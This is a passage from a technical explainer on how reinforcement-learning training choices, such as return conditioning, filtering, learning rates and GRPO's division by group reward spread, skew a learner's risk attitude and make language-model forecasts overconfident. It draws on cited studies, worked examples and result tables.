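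The condition holds automatically in deterministic environments, where a sequence of actions that succeeded once will succeed again. Most standard benchmarks for these methods are deterministic or nearly so, which made the problem harder to notice. Filtered training on school mathematics should also be less affected, because the answer key doesn't change between attempts. Filtered training on trades or laboratory experiments is much closer to the gambling game.

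Paster and colleagues' remedy, called ESPER, replaces each episode's return with an average over similar episodes. First, a network sorts episodes into clusters. Training rewards it for clusters that help predict the player's actions and penalises clusters that help predict the environment's responses. Second, the method averages the returns in each cluster. Third, a model learns to predict actions from the situation and that average. In the gambling game, a good clustering puts each action in its own cluster, with average returns of 1, −2.5 and −5. A user who asks for a return of 1 then always gets the sure payment.

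The table gives each method's best average score, where 1 is the maximum. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) is a comparison method designed to learn low estimates of each action's value.

| Task | Return-conditioned | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling game | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 (at most 0.2 in the paper's text) | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The two figures for Connect Four conflict, and the lower one is more plausible because a simpler return-conditioned network scored 0.24. The opponent plays perfectly except that it sometimes fails to block the rightmost column. Half of the data come from a strong player, and half from a player who only stacks pieces in that column. The stacker's lucky wins have the same label as the strong player's wins, so the return-conditioned model learns to imitate both.

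The 2048 task has a pass/fail reward for building a 128 tile. Training on only the winning games therefore moves the model in the right direction, but after one round of selection the data still contains a lot of lucky play. Expert iteration could continue from there by sampling new games.

ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its adversarial training is sensitive to settings. In the gambling game, versions whose clusters leaked information about luck performed worse. If a trainer can repeat the same choice many times, it is simpler to average the outcomes directly.

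### Abandoning the losers

A learner that gathers its own data can develop the opposite bias. Suppose a sure option pays 0.5 and a gamble pays either 1 or 0. The learner starts with the gamble and switches permanently to the sure option once its average winnings fall below 0.5. If the gamble wins half the time, the two options are equally good, but half of all learners lose their first gamble and quit. By the tenth gamble 75% have quit, by the hundredth 92%, and eventually all of them do. Learners who overrate the gamble correct their mistake, because they keep playing until the average comes down.

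Even when the gamble is clearly better, winning 60% of the time, two thirds of learners eventually abandon it. Requiring every learner to gamble at least 10 times before deciding lowers that share to 41%, and requiring at least 100 lowers it to 3.5%.

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) called this the *hot stove effect*. The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on any stove lid again, even a cold one. *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* applies the idea to company founders. A founder who takes a job after one devastating loss gets no further evidence about what new ventures usually pay.

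Denrell later extended the argument, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024), to learners who sample a disappointing option less instead of dropping it completely. Suppose an option pays +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the learner samples it three more times after a first payoff of +1 but only once more after −1. The later payoffs average zero, so the estimate shrinks on average to +1/4 after a good start but only to −1/2 after a bad one. Across many learners, the average estimate is −0.125, although the option is worth 0 and every learner computed its average correctly.

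Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002), in *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, found the same effect in simulated bees. Real bumblebees prefer flowers that always hold the same amount of nectar. When every blue flower held 2 µl, and a third of yellow flowers held 6 µl and the rest nothing, about 85% of visits went to blue, although the averages were equal. The usual explanation is that a second microlitre is worth less to a bee than the first. Niv and colleagues did not build this into their simulated bees. They fed the raw amount of nectar into a small neural network and evolved its learning rules over 500 generations, selecting for total nectar. The evolved bees still preferred the constant flowers, even when they had evolved in a world where no flower type varied in nectar.

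These bees had a very high learning rate, about 0.8, so each visit moves the estimate 80% of the way to the latest payoff. One empty flower lowers an estimate of 0.5 µl to 0.1. The bee then mostly visits the steady flowers, so the low estimate remains uncorrected. Niv and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions about how the bee chooses, this happens at any learning rate above zero and gets worse as the rate rises. Their proof covers a choice between a varying option and a constant one. For two varying options, they relied on simulations.

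### Learning rate, exploration and skew

Whether the effect outweighs a gamble's higher average depends on how fast the learner updates and how much it explores. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (Denrell, 2007) gives a formal theory of this, and *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* (Toyokawa and Gaissmaier, 2022) restates the theory's condition for preferring the safe option in a simple case. A sure option pays 1, and a gamble has normally distributed payoffs with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1. The learner updates its estimates of the two options at a learning rate $\alpha$ and chooses between them with a softmax rule, where $\beta$ sets how strongly it favours the higher estimate. A lower $\beta$ means more exploration. The learner ends up preferring the safe option, which is worse on average, when $\alpha(\beta+1)>2$.

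A short derivation shows where this comes from. The estimate $Q$ of the gamble changes only when the learner gambles. With a sure payoff of $s$, the average wait until the next gamble is $1+e^{\beta(s-Q)}$ rounds, so low estimates last much longer than high ones. Averaging this wait over the distribution of estimates gives the long-run share of rounds in which the learner gambles:

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left[-\beta\left(\mu-s-\dfrac{\alpha\beta\sigma^2}{2(2-\alpha)}\right)\right]}.$$

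Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the gamble's mean and variance. The learner behaves as if it subtracted a penalty for variance from the mean, although its designer included no such penalty. The table applies the formula to Toyokawa and Gaissmaier's example.

| Learning rate $\alpha$ | Choice sharpness $\beta$ | $\alpha(\beta+1)$ | Rounds spent on the better gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.4 | 78% |
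| 0.1 | 7 | 0.8 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 4.0 | 1% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 3.2 | 18% |

Choosing more sharply helps a slow learner, whose estimates average over many payoffs, and ruins a faster one, whose estimates mostly reflect recent luck.

The evidence from people is mixed. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier fitted this kind of model to 585 participants in online choice tasks. Where the gamble was the better option, people with a higher $\alpha(\beta+1)$ gambled less, as the theory predicts. But most had low learning rates, and the median value among people who worked alone was only 0.3, so the theory predicts little harm for them. In *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, Biele, Erev and Ert found that the typical participant did not become risk-averse when the options' payoffs changed over time.

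The direction of the bias also depends on the shape of the gamble. Denrell's 2007 theory shows that a risk-neutral learner can come to prefer a sure payment over a symmetric gamble with the same expected value, even with an optimal learning policy. When the gamble is negatively skewed, meaning it usually pays a little and occasionally loses a lot, the learner can become risk-seeking instead.

This is easy to compute for an extreme learner that remembers only the gamble's last payoff. It picks the option that seems better 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. The sure option pays 0.5, and every gamble in the table also averages 0.5. The learner gambles again after an average of 1.1 rounds if the last payoff was above 0.5, and after an average of 10 rounds if it was below 0.5.

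| Gamble | Rounds spent gambling |
|---|---|
| 10 with probability 5%, otherwise 0 | 10% |
| 1 with probability 50%, otherwise 0 | 18% |
| 1 with probability 95%, otherwise −9 | 64% |

This learner avoids gambles with rare jackpots and accepts gambles with rare disasters. Accepting rare disasters is the more dangerous mistake in trading or operating machinery. Small samples produce a similar pattern even when learners never abandon a gamble, since 60% of learners who try the last gamble ten times never see a loss. In *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, Fujikawa therefore treats reliance on small samples as a separate explanation to weigh against the hot stove effect.

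Showing learners what they would have earned from the option they didn't choose removes much of the problem, because they can then correct their low estimate of it. Denrell's theory predicts that this information increases risk taking. A trading simulator can easily supply it because the price history includes the stocks that the model didn't buy, but a laboratory usually can't, because nobody knows how an experiment would have turned out without running it.

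### When noisy options look too good

An overrated option does little lasting damage if the learner keeps sampling it. But if the choice is final, or the data are fixed, nothing corrects the error and noisy options have an advantage.

*Q-learning* has this problem built in. It estimates the value of each action in each state. After each action, it moves that action's estimate towards the reward received plus the highest estimated value in the next state. Suppose two next actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is +1 three times in four, so it averages 0.5. This overestimate is called *maximisation bias*. Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010) reduces it by learning two sets of estimates from separate experience, using one set to choose the action and the other to estimate its value.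 In the example, that estimate averages 0.

Smith and Winkler described the same problem for human decision makers in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). When someone evaluates many options and picks the one with the best score, that option will on average turn out worse than its score. Suppose a safe option is known to be worth 1, and ten risky ones are each worth 0. If each risky option is tested once, with a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, there is an 82% chance that at least one scores above 1 and the decision maker picks a risky option. If each is tested 16 times independently and the results are averaged, the chance falls below 0.1%. Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each score towards the value expected before testing, with larger adjustments for noisier scores.

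Learners trained on fixed data sets are especially likely to overrate actions that succeeded by luck. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes offline reinforcement learning as learning from a fixed log, where the analyst cannot change the choices that produced the data. If a rarely tried action happened to do well in the log, the learner can't try it again to check. CQL's deliberately low estimates guard against this error.

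Policy gradient training of language models doesn't pick the highest of several estimated values, so it doesn't have this bias by default. Developers can add it afterwards. If they train twenty versions of a trading model and release the one with the best three-month return, they favour the versions that took the most risk, even if each training run was risk-neutral.

### Early lock-in

The hot stove formula doesn't carry over directly to policy gradients either, because a policy gradient learner stores probabilities instead of value estimates. *Learning and Risk Aversion* (Oyarzun and Sarin, 2011) gives a more general test, based on how the probability of repeating an action depends on the payoff it just earned. As with the reward functions in the previous section, a curve that flattens as payoffs rise favours safe actions on average, one that steepens favours risky ones, and a straight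 line favours neither. The paper's long-run results also require slow learning. The curve can come from the learning rule instead of the payoff, as in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Tobia and colleagues, 2014), which deliberately creates an attitude to risk by giving good and bad surprises unequal weight.

A policy gradient step changes the log-odds of an action in proportion to the payoff, so the change in probability is also nearly linear for small steps, but not for large ones. Suppose a model takes a gamble 10% of the time, and each win or loss shifts its log-odds by 2. A win raises the probability to 45% and a loss lowers it to 1.5%, so the average of the two is 23%. If the model starts at 90%, shifts of the same size lower the average to 77%. Large steps therefore pull the average towards an even split, but individual runs can end far apart. A run that falls to 1.5%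 has few chances to recover because the model rarely takes the gamble again.

Geodesic, an AI alignment research group, studied how such early differences grow. Its toy model has a softmax policy trained with RLOO and three actions, two of which earn the same high reward while the third earns less. The average update to an action's logit is its probability times its advantage. If the two good actions have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 and earn 1, while the third earns 0, both good actions have an advantage of 0.7. Their updates are 0.14 and 0.07, so the more common one is reinforced more and its lead grows. When the two start equally likely, chance in the first few samples decides which one dominates. Smaller groups and higher learning rates made the final results vary more between runs.

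Training can also reinforce a method the model already uses often more strongly, for a while, than one with a higher average reward. Suppose a steady method earns 0.8 and the model uses it 30% of the time, a bolder method averages 1 but the model uses it 5% of the time, and everything else earns 0. The average reward is 0.29, so the updates are 0.153 for the steady method and 0.036 for the bolder one. In Geodesic's model, exact updates always reach the highest reward eventually, but training may stop long before that. With small groups, some runs from the same starting point moved to the higher-reward action early and others did not.

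This dynamic strengthens whatever the model already tended to do, so a cautious starting model can become more cautious and a bold one bolder. It does not inherently favor risk or caution. Geodesic presents this model of the dynamic as an aid to intuition, not as evidence about language models.

Noisy rewards make it harder for a rare but better option to become common. Suppose the bold method averages 1 because it gets a reward of 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. With groups of eight rollouts, only 4% of groups contain a bold attempt that succeeds, so the first success comes after about 25 updates on average. Until then, every bold attempt fails, and each failure makes the model less likely to try the bold method again. A short run with small groups may end before the first success.

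## Dividing rewards by the group's spread: how GRPO distorts forecasts and gambles

The biases above come from choices about rewards and data, such as a pass mark or a filter. GRPO can add another through the algorithm itself, because it divides rewards by the group's spread, which depends on the sampled outcomes. When outcomes are uncertain, this division can turn a reward for honest forecasts into a reward for extreme ones. It can also make a ruinous gamble look better than a sure payment.

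### Overconfident forecasts in two experiments

Bereket and Leskovec demonstrated the effect on forecasts most clearly. Their synthetic task has 20 categories of yes-or-no questions, and the "language model" is only a table of adjustable numbers. For each category, it holds a probability distribution over 99 possible forecasts, from 1% to 99%. The model samples a forecast, and the trainer gives it the log score for the one recorded answer. The true rates are known, so we know what the model should have learned.

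PPO, RLOO and GRPO without spread normalisation all learned the rates almost exactly. Standard GRPO learned to forecast 99% for every category with a rate above one half and 1% for every category below it.

| Algorithm | ECE: synthetic | ECE: gene task | AUROC: synthetic | AUROC: gene task | Accuracy: synthetic | Accuracy: gene task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
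| GRPO without spread normalisation | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The ECE was 0.239 because the model gave 99% confidence on every question but was on the right side of 50% for only 75.1% of them, a gap of 23.9 points. Accuracy did not suffer, because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. AUROC fell because the model gave the same 99% to a category with a rate of 55% and one with a rate of 95%, so it could no longer rank them.

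The second experiment trained a real language model, Qwen3-4B, on data from a CRISPR screen. In the screen, biologists lowered the activity of about 2,000 genes one at a time and measured the effect on human cells. Each prompt named one of these genes and 15 marker genes that describe a feature of the cell. The model had to give the probability, from 1 to 99%, that lowering the gene's activity would strongly affect that feature. The effect was strong in half of the examples. Bereket and Leskovec used four rollouts per question in training and tested the model on genes absent from the training data.

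The results had the same pattern. GRPO's expected calibration error (ECE) reached 0.292, close to the 0.32 or so that a model with 67% accuracy would have if it only ever answered 1% or 99%. The three other methods stayed at or below 0.040, even though training went through the same recorded outcomes up to 16 times.

Only removing spread normalisation fixed GRPO's calibration. Clipping does not explain the difference between GRPO and the other methods, because GRPO's ECE in the synthetic task was 0.239 with or without clipping, and no other method exceeded 0.008. GRPO's division by response length is not the cause either, because Bereket and Leskovec trained all the gene models without it.

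The choice of checkpoint may exaggerate the gap in the gene task. For the three calibrated methods, Bereket and Leskovec used the checkpoint with the best validation reward, which came late in training. They took the GRPO model from the same point, although its validation reward had begun to fall much earlier. Stopping GRPO at its best checkpoint would probably produce a less overconfident model.

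### Why the forecast runs to the extreme

All the rollouts in a forecasting group answer the same question, and the trainer scores them against the same recorded outcome. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, half the rollouts forecast 70%, and the other half forecast 80%. The reward is the negative Brier score.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event fails to happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
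| Reward for forecasting 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Reward for forecasting 80% | −0.04 | −0.64 | −0.22 |
| Advantage of 80%, group mean subtracted | +0.025 | −0.075 | −0.005 |
| Advantage of 80%, after dividing by the spread | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

The higher forecast loses three times as much when the event fails to happen as it gains when the event happens, which makes 70% the better forecast. Dividing by the group's spread makes the gain and the loss equal, so the higher forecast earns more on average because the event happens more often than not.

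Bereket and Leskovec give an approximate formula for the general case. Let $r(q,1)$ and $r(q,0)$ be the rewards for forecasting $q$ when the event does and does not happen, and let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the model's average rewards in those two cases. For an event with probability $p$, the expected advantage after the division is about

$$\frac{p\,\big(r(q,1)-\mu_1\big)}{\sigma_1+\epsilon}+\frac{(1-p)\,\big(r(q,0)-\mu_0\big)}{\sigma_0+\epsilon}.$$

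Here $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are the typical spreads of rewards within a group in the two cases. If the model's forecasts are distributed evenly between 0 and 1, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are equal, and the division only rescales the update. Once the forecasts gather above 50%, $\sigma_0$ exceeds $\sigma_1$, so the division shrinks the penalty for a miss more than the reward for a hit. The model then becomes more confident, which widens the difference between the two spreads. Bereket and Leskovec found this feedback in calculations with the log score and the Brier score. They expected it for other proper scoring rules but did not prove it.

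The following derivation is not from their paper. It covers any smooth proper scoring rule, for a model whose forecasts on a question lie close together. Because the expected score of such a rule peaks at the true probability, its slopes must have the form

$$\frac{\partial r(q,1)}{\partial q}=(1-q)\,w(q),\qquad \frac{\partial r(q,0)}{\partial q}=-q\,w(q),$$

where $w(q)$ is positive. It equals 2 for the Brier score and $1/(q(1-q))$ for the log score. Suppose the forecasts in a group lie close to $m$, with mean $\bar q$ and standard deviation $s$. After subtracting the group mean, rollout $i$ has an advantage of about $(1-m)\,w(m)\,(q_i-\bar q)$ if the event happens and $-m\,w(m)\,(q_i-\bar q)$ if it does not. The average over the two outcomes is

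$$w(m)\,(p-m)\,(q_i-\bar q).$$

This favours higher forecasts when $m$ is below $p$ and lower ones when $m$ is above it, so training settles at the true probability. But the standard deviation of the group's rewards is $(1-m)\,w(m)\,s$ if the event happens and $m\,w(m)\,s$ if it does not. Dividing by it cancels the slope in both cases and leaves only the sign, so the average becomes

$$(2p-1)\,\frac{q_i-\bar q}{s}.$$

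The push does not depend on the current forecast $m$ or the scoring rule. For an event with a 70% chance, the upward push has a strength of 0.4 whether the current forecast is 20%, 70% or 95%, so the forecast keeps rising until it reaches the highest value allowed. For an event with a 30% chance, it falls to the lowest. If the event's chance is exactly 50%, there is no systematic push, so nothing corrects the forecast if it drifts. The derivation ignores $\epsilon$, which matters only when the rewards in a group are almost identical.

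Larger groups don't help, because they add more forecasts of the same outcome, not more outcomes.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, extended the analysis to questions with several possible answers. If answer $k$ has probability $p_k$, and $\sigma_k$ is the spread of rewards when $k$ turns out to be right, then in large groups the update pushes the forecast towards

$$\tilde p_k\propto\frac{p_k}{\sigma_k+\epsilon}$$

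and not towards $p_k$. The two agree only if all the spreads are equal. When the likelier answers have the smaller spreads, this false target is more extreme than the truth. Otherwise it can be flatter, or it can shift probability from one answer to another. Overconfidence is therefore not the only possible result.

The target also moves as the model learns. For a yes-or-no question with forecasts close to $m$, the odds of the false target are the true odds multiplied by the odds of the current forecast. If the model forecasts 20% for an event with a 70% chance, the target is 37%, which is too low. The target rises with the forecast. When the forecast reaches the correct 70%, the target is 84%, and it continues towards 100%. A filter that keeps only correct forecasts multiplies the odds in the same way.

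### When each rollout has its own outcome

On a mathematics or coding problem, each rollout gives its own answer and earns its own pass or fail. The division does less harm here. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, the standard deviation of the rewards in a very large group settles at $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, whatever the luck of individual rollouts. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, show that the expected update is then

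$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla_\theta\big[2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big].$$

GRPO therefore maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over prompts, where an ordinary policy gradient would maximise the average of $p$. Because $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ always rises with $p$, training still makes success more likely on each prompt, but it changes the relative weight of prompts. A small improvement in $p$ has a weight of 2 on a prompt that the model solves half the time, 4.6 on one that it solves 5% or 95% of the time, and 10 at 1% or 99%. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) also describes GRPO as optimising an increasing function of the probability of a correct answer.

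Groups in practice are much smaller, and Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the exact update for any group size. If $k$ of $G$ rollouts succeed, GRPO moves the model by

$$\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average gradients of the log-probability over the successful and the failed rollouts. The update is largest for an even split and zero if all the rollouts succeed or all fail.

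These silent groups remove much of the extra weight on hard prompts. With groups of eight, about two thirds of the groups on a prompt with a 5% success rate contain only failures. The average update on that prompt is 54% of what it would be with large groups, compared with 93% on a prompt that the model solves half the time. This reduces the hard prompt's weight from 2.3 times that of the other prompt to about 1.3 times. The division can still have a considerable overall effect. Using measured solve rates for 215,608 problems from the Big-Math data set, Bay and Yearick estimate that it raises very hard and very easy prompts' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%.

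Dr. GRPO avoids this reweighting, which Liu and colleagues call a difficulty bias. In Bay and Yearick's notation, its update has a factor of $\sigma^2$, while GRPO's has a factor of $\sigma$. A group with one success in eight moves the model 66% as far as an evenly split group under GRPO, but 44% as far under Dr. GRPO. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) confirms that the expected update without the division is the gradient of the pass rate multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, so every prompt has the same weight.

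Whether equal weights are better depends on the developer's goal. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with 6,000 prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled. A developer who wants a model to solve new kinds of problem may therefore prefer GRPO's weighting, but one who wants the highest average pass rate has a reason to drop it.

Small groups also give inaccurate estimates of how much better or worse a response is than the model's average. Suppose a model solves a prompt 5% of the time. A correct response is 0.95 better than the model's average, but any group of eight that contains it has a mean of at least 0.125, so its advantage before the division is at most 0.875. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that correct responses to hard prompts get too little credit in groups that contain both successes and failures, and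 that dividing by the spread does not remove the bias. Without the division, the errors cancel on average across all groups, including those with only successes or only failures, so they do not change the direction of the expected update.

### Rare disasters and rare jackpots

When rewards are pass/fail and outcomes are independent, a rollout's advantage is higher if it passes than if it fails, whatever the other rollouts in its group earn. This holds even after dividing by the group's spread, so an action that passes more often has a higher expected advantage at any group size. When rewards can take more than two values, an action with a higher average reward is not guaranteed a higher expected advantage.

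In a hypothetical group of eight rollouts, four take a sure reward of 1. The other four each take an independent gamble that pays 1.1 with probability 99% and −100 otherwise. The gamble's expected reward is 0.089, and the expected average across all eight rollouts is 0.54, so the gamble's true advantage is about −0.46.

In 96% of such groups, no gamble fails. The rewards are then four 1s and four 1.1s, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Dividing by this turns the small difference in reward into an advantage of +1 for each gamble and −1 for each sure payment. In almost all the remaining groups, exactly one gamble fails. The standard deviation is then 33, and the rollout that lost 100 points gets an advantage of −2.65. The other seven, including the three successful gambles, get about +0.38 each. Averaged over all groups, the gamble's normalised advantage is about +0.95, so GRPO makes the gamble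 more likely.

The disaster counts for so little because one value among eight can't be more than $\sqrt7\approx2.65$ standard deviations from the mean. A loss of a million points would also count as −2.65, and the gamble's average advantage would still be +0.95. If GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, the rare groups with a disaster would produce updates large enough to outweigh the many small gains.

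The sign is correct when groups are very large, because nearly every group contains some disasters and the spread used as the divisor hardly varies. In the table, half of each group always takes the gamble.

| Group size | Groups with no disaster | Gamble's expected advantage after division |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96% | +0.95 |
| 64 | 72% | +0.69 |
| 200 | 37% | +0.31 |
| 600 | 5% | −0.01 |
| Unlimited | 0% | −0.06 |

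The sign changes between 500 and 600 rollouts, far more than the eight or sixteen that Bay and Yearick describe as conventional. If the gambling rollouts share one draw, as when they all buy the same stock on the same day, they gain or lose together and no group size changes the sign. The gamble then has an advantage of +1 in 99% of groups and −1 in the rest, which averages +0.98 at any group size.

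A rare jackpot produces the opposite mistake. A gamble that pays 0.9 with probability 99% and 102 otherwise is worth 1.91 on average, nearly twice the sure reward, and its true advantage is +0.46. But its normalised advantage in groups of eight is −0.95, so training moves the model away from it.

In small groups, GRPO favours an option that usually comes out slightly ahead, however large its occasional losses. It does not favour variance as such, since a gamble that is symmetric around the sure payment has an expected advantage of zero with or without the division. The learner that remembered only its last payoff made the same mistakes because it sampled an option less after a bad result, but GRPO can make them even when it samples both options equally often.

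### Forecasting real events

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues encountered the problem in practice before Bereket and Leskovec's paper, in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025). They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The model read news headlines from before a chosen date and stated a probability, and the reward was the negative Brier score. The questions were in chronological order, and each appeared only once because repeated passes led the model to memorise outcomes.

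With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% for an otherwise identical version without spread normalisation. Some events are nearly certain, so the share alone does not prove overconfidence. The model's reasoning is stronger evidence, as one answer included "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1", and another described a chance as "almost zero" and then gave exactly 0. Turtel and colleagues attribute the extreme forecasts to the loss of asymmetry between small gains for correct overconfident forecasts and large penalties for rare misses, as in the 70% example above.

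In Turtel and colleagues' runs, dropping the division sometimes made the model switch between English and Chinese or write gibberish. They therefore added penalties for both, and for missing explanations, when they moved to a larger set of roughly 100,000 questions, most of them generated automatically. They also trained with ReMax, which subtracts a baseline and does not divide by the spread. The table gives results on 1,265 later questions, with a missing forecast counted as 50%.

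| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without spread normalisation | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, ensemble of seven | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Both training methods improved on the original model in accuracy and calibration, but neither came close to the market. In a simulation that bought or sold one share on every question, with one cent added for costs, ReMax made $52 on $433 of bets, the modified GRPO model made $54 on $428, and o1 made $39. A forecaster with a worse Brier score than the market can still profit if its forecasts contain information that the prices lack. Nearly all of the ReMax profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. These profits come from simulated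 trades on one test set, so they are weaker evidence than the Brier scores.

Ye and colleagues ran the most direct later test, on a much larger model, the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air. The model searched a dated news archive and gave a probability for each possible answer to questions from Polymarket. They trained it with two rewards, the Brier score and the log score, each with and without spread normalisation, and kept everything else fixed. With several possible answers, the Brier score sums the squared errors over all of them, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

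| Training reward | Spread normalisation | Brier score | Invalid forecasts, of 3,188 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | 13 |

For comparison, the untrained model scored 0.731, and giving every answer the same probability scored 0.771. Training on the log score with the division therefore left the model worse than before, and slightly worse than uniform guessing. Invalid forecasts count as 2, the worst possible score. They explain about half of the gap under the Brier reward, which shrinks to roughly 0.71 against 0.67 without them, and almost none of the gap under the log reward.

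Ye and colleagues split the Brier score into parts and found that the division mainly worsened calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The model's ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones changed much less. The forecasts became too extreme, as they had in the gene task, and accuracy did not differ significantly under either reward. The confidence intervals cover variation between questions but not between training runs, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, though its direction was the same under both rewards.

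In Turtel and colleagues' runs, dropping the division seemed to make the text less stable, but in Ye and colleagues' Brier runs, keeping it produced forty times as many invalid forecasts as dropping it. Together, these results don't show that the division reliably stabilises training on noisy outcomes.

GRPO with a Brier reward has become a common way to train forecasting agents. *FutureWorld* (2026), for example, uses it on live questions. Code described as GRPO may or may not divide rewards by the group's spread, so anyone auditing such a model needs to check that setting.

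### The case for keeping the division

The main defence of spread normalisation is that it speeds up training. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that it gives each prompt a suitable step size. When a model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds on a prompt, the slope of the pass rate changes little as the parameters change, so a large step is safe. When the model succeeds half the time, the slope can change faster, so a smaller step is safer. Ge and colleagues proved that the pass rate's curvature is at most proportional to the variance of the rewards on the prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives larger steps where this limit on the curvature is lower.

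GRPO has a better guaranteed rate of convergence than the same method without the division if the standard deviation of the rewards, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. This condition is not demanding, since the standard deviation of pass/fail rewards can't exceed 0.5. The guarantee also depends on stricter assumptions, namely that each question has one correct answer, the grader makes no errors, the trainer knows the exact gradient, and updates on one prompt don't interfere with another.

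In experiments on mathematics problems, dividing by the spread helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model, mostly in the middle of training, when the spread of rewards varied between prompts. It made no statistically significant difference for a 7-billion-parameter model. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) also found little effect in short runs on school mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was 52.6% with standard GRPO, and 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs that removed both this division and the length normalisation.

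Ge and colleagues' argument does not apply to forecasts of uncertain events. They treat the divisor as a property of the prompt, so dividing by it changes how fast the model learns from each prompt but not what it learns. In a forecasting group, the divisor depends on whether the event happens. The step size therefore does too, and the expected update moves the model towards the wrong forecast.

The division can also amplify noise where there is little to learn. Suppose eight rollouts are equally good, but their rewards differ by a few thousandths because of measurement error. After the division, their advantages are about as large as those of eight rollouts that differ greatly in quality. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's update for a prompt that is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. The problem is less severe in pass/fail mathematics, because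 a group with identical results gives no update, but continuous rewards, such as trading returns, rarely tie exactly.

Training usually also penalises the model for moving away from the starting model. Yao and colleagues show that including this penalty in the reward before dividing by the group's spread changes the divisor, so the model no longer optimises the intended balance between reward and penalty. Their method divides the task reward first and adds the penalty afterwards.

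A developer can keep some of the benefit of adaptive step sizes without dividing by each group's spread. Ge and colleagues propose a variant, IS-GRPO, that selects prompts in proportion to the standard deviation of their rewards and keeps the update aligned with the ordinary gradient. In tests on mathematics, it kept a small lead at 7 billion parameters. For noisy outcomes, a simpler option is to divide every advantage by the same fixed number. This controls the size of the updates, and because the number doesn't depend on the outcomes, a proper scoring rule still rewards the true probability.

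## Setting the attitude to risk on purpose

Pass marks and missing penalties change a model's attitude to risk by accident, but a trainer can also change it on purpose by replacing the average reward with an objective that depends on the spread of rewards. This makes sense if a rare terrible result does more harm than its effect on the average reward suggests, or if the trainer wants the model to try more unusual ideas.

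### Exponential utility

One of the earliest such objectives comes from a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson, as Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) recount in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. Instead of the mean of the reward $R$, the trainer maximises

$$U_b=\frac1b\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{bR}\big].$$

A positive $b$ gives extra weight to high rewards and makes the objective risk-seeking. A negative $b$ makes it risk-averse. As $b$ approaches zero, $U_b$ approaches the mean. For very large positive or negative $b$, it approaches the best or the worst possible reward. If $R$ is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula reduces to

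$$U_b=\mu+\frac{b\,\sigma^2}{2}.$$

A gamble with a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 1 therefore scores 1.05 at $b=0.5$ and beats a sure payment of 1. At $b=-0.5$ it scores 0.55 and loses. The two options tie at $b=0.4$.

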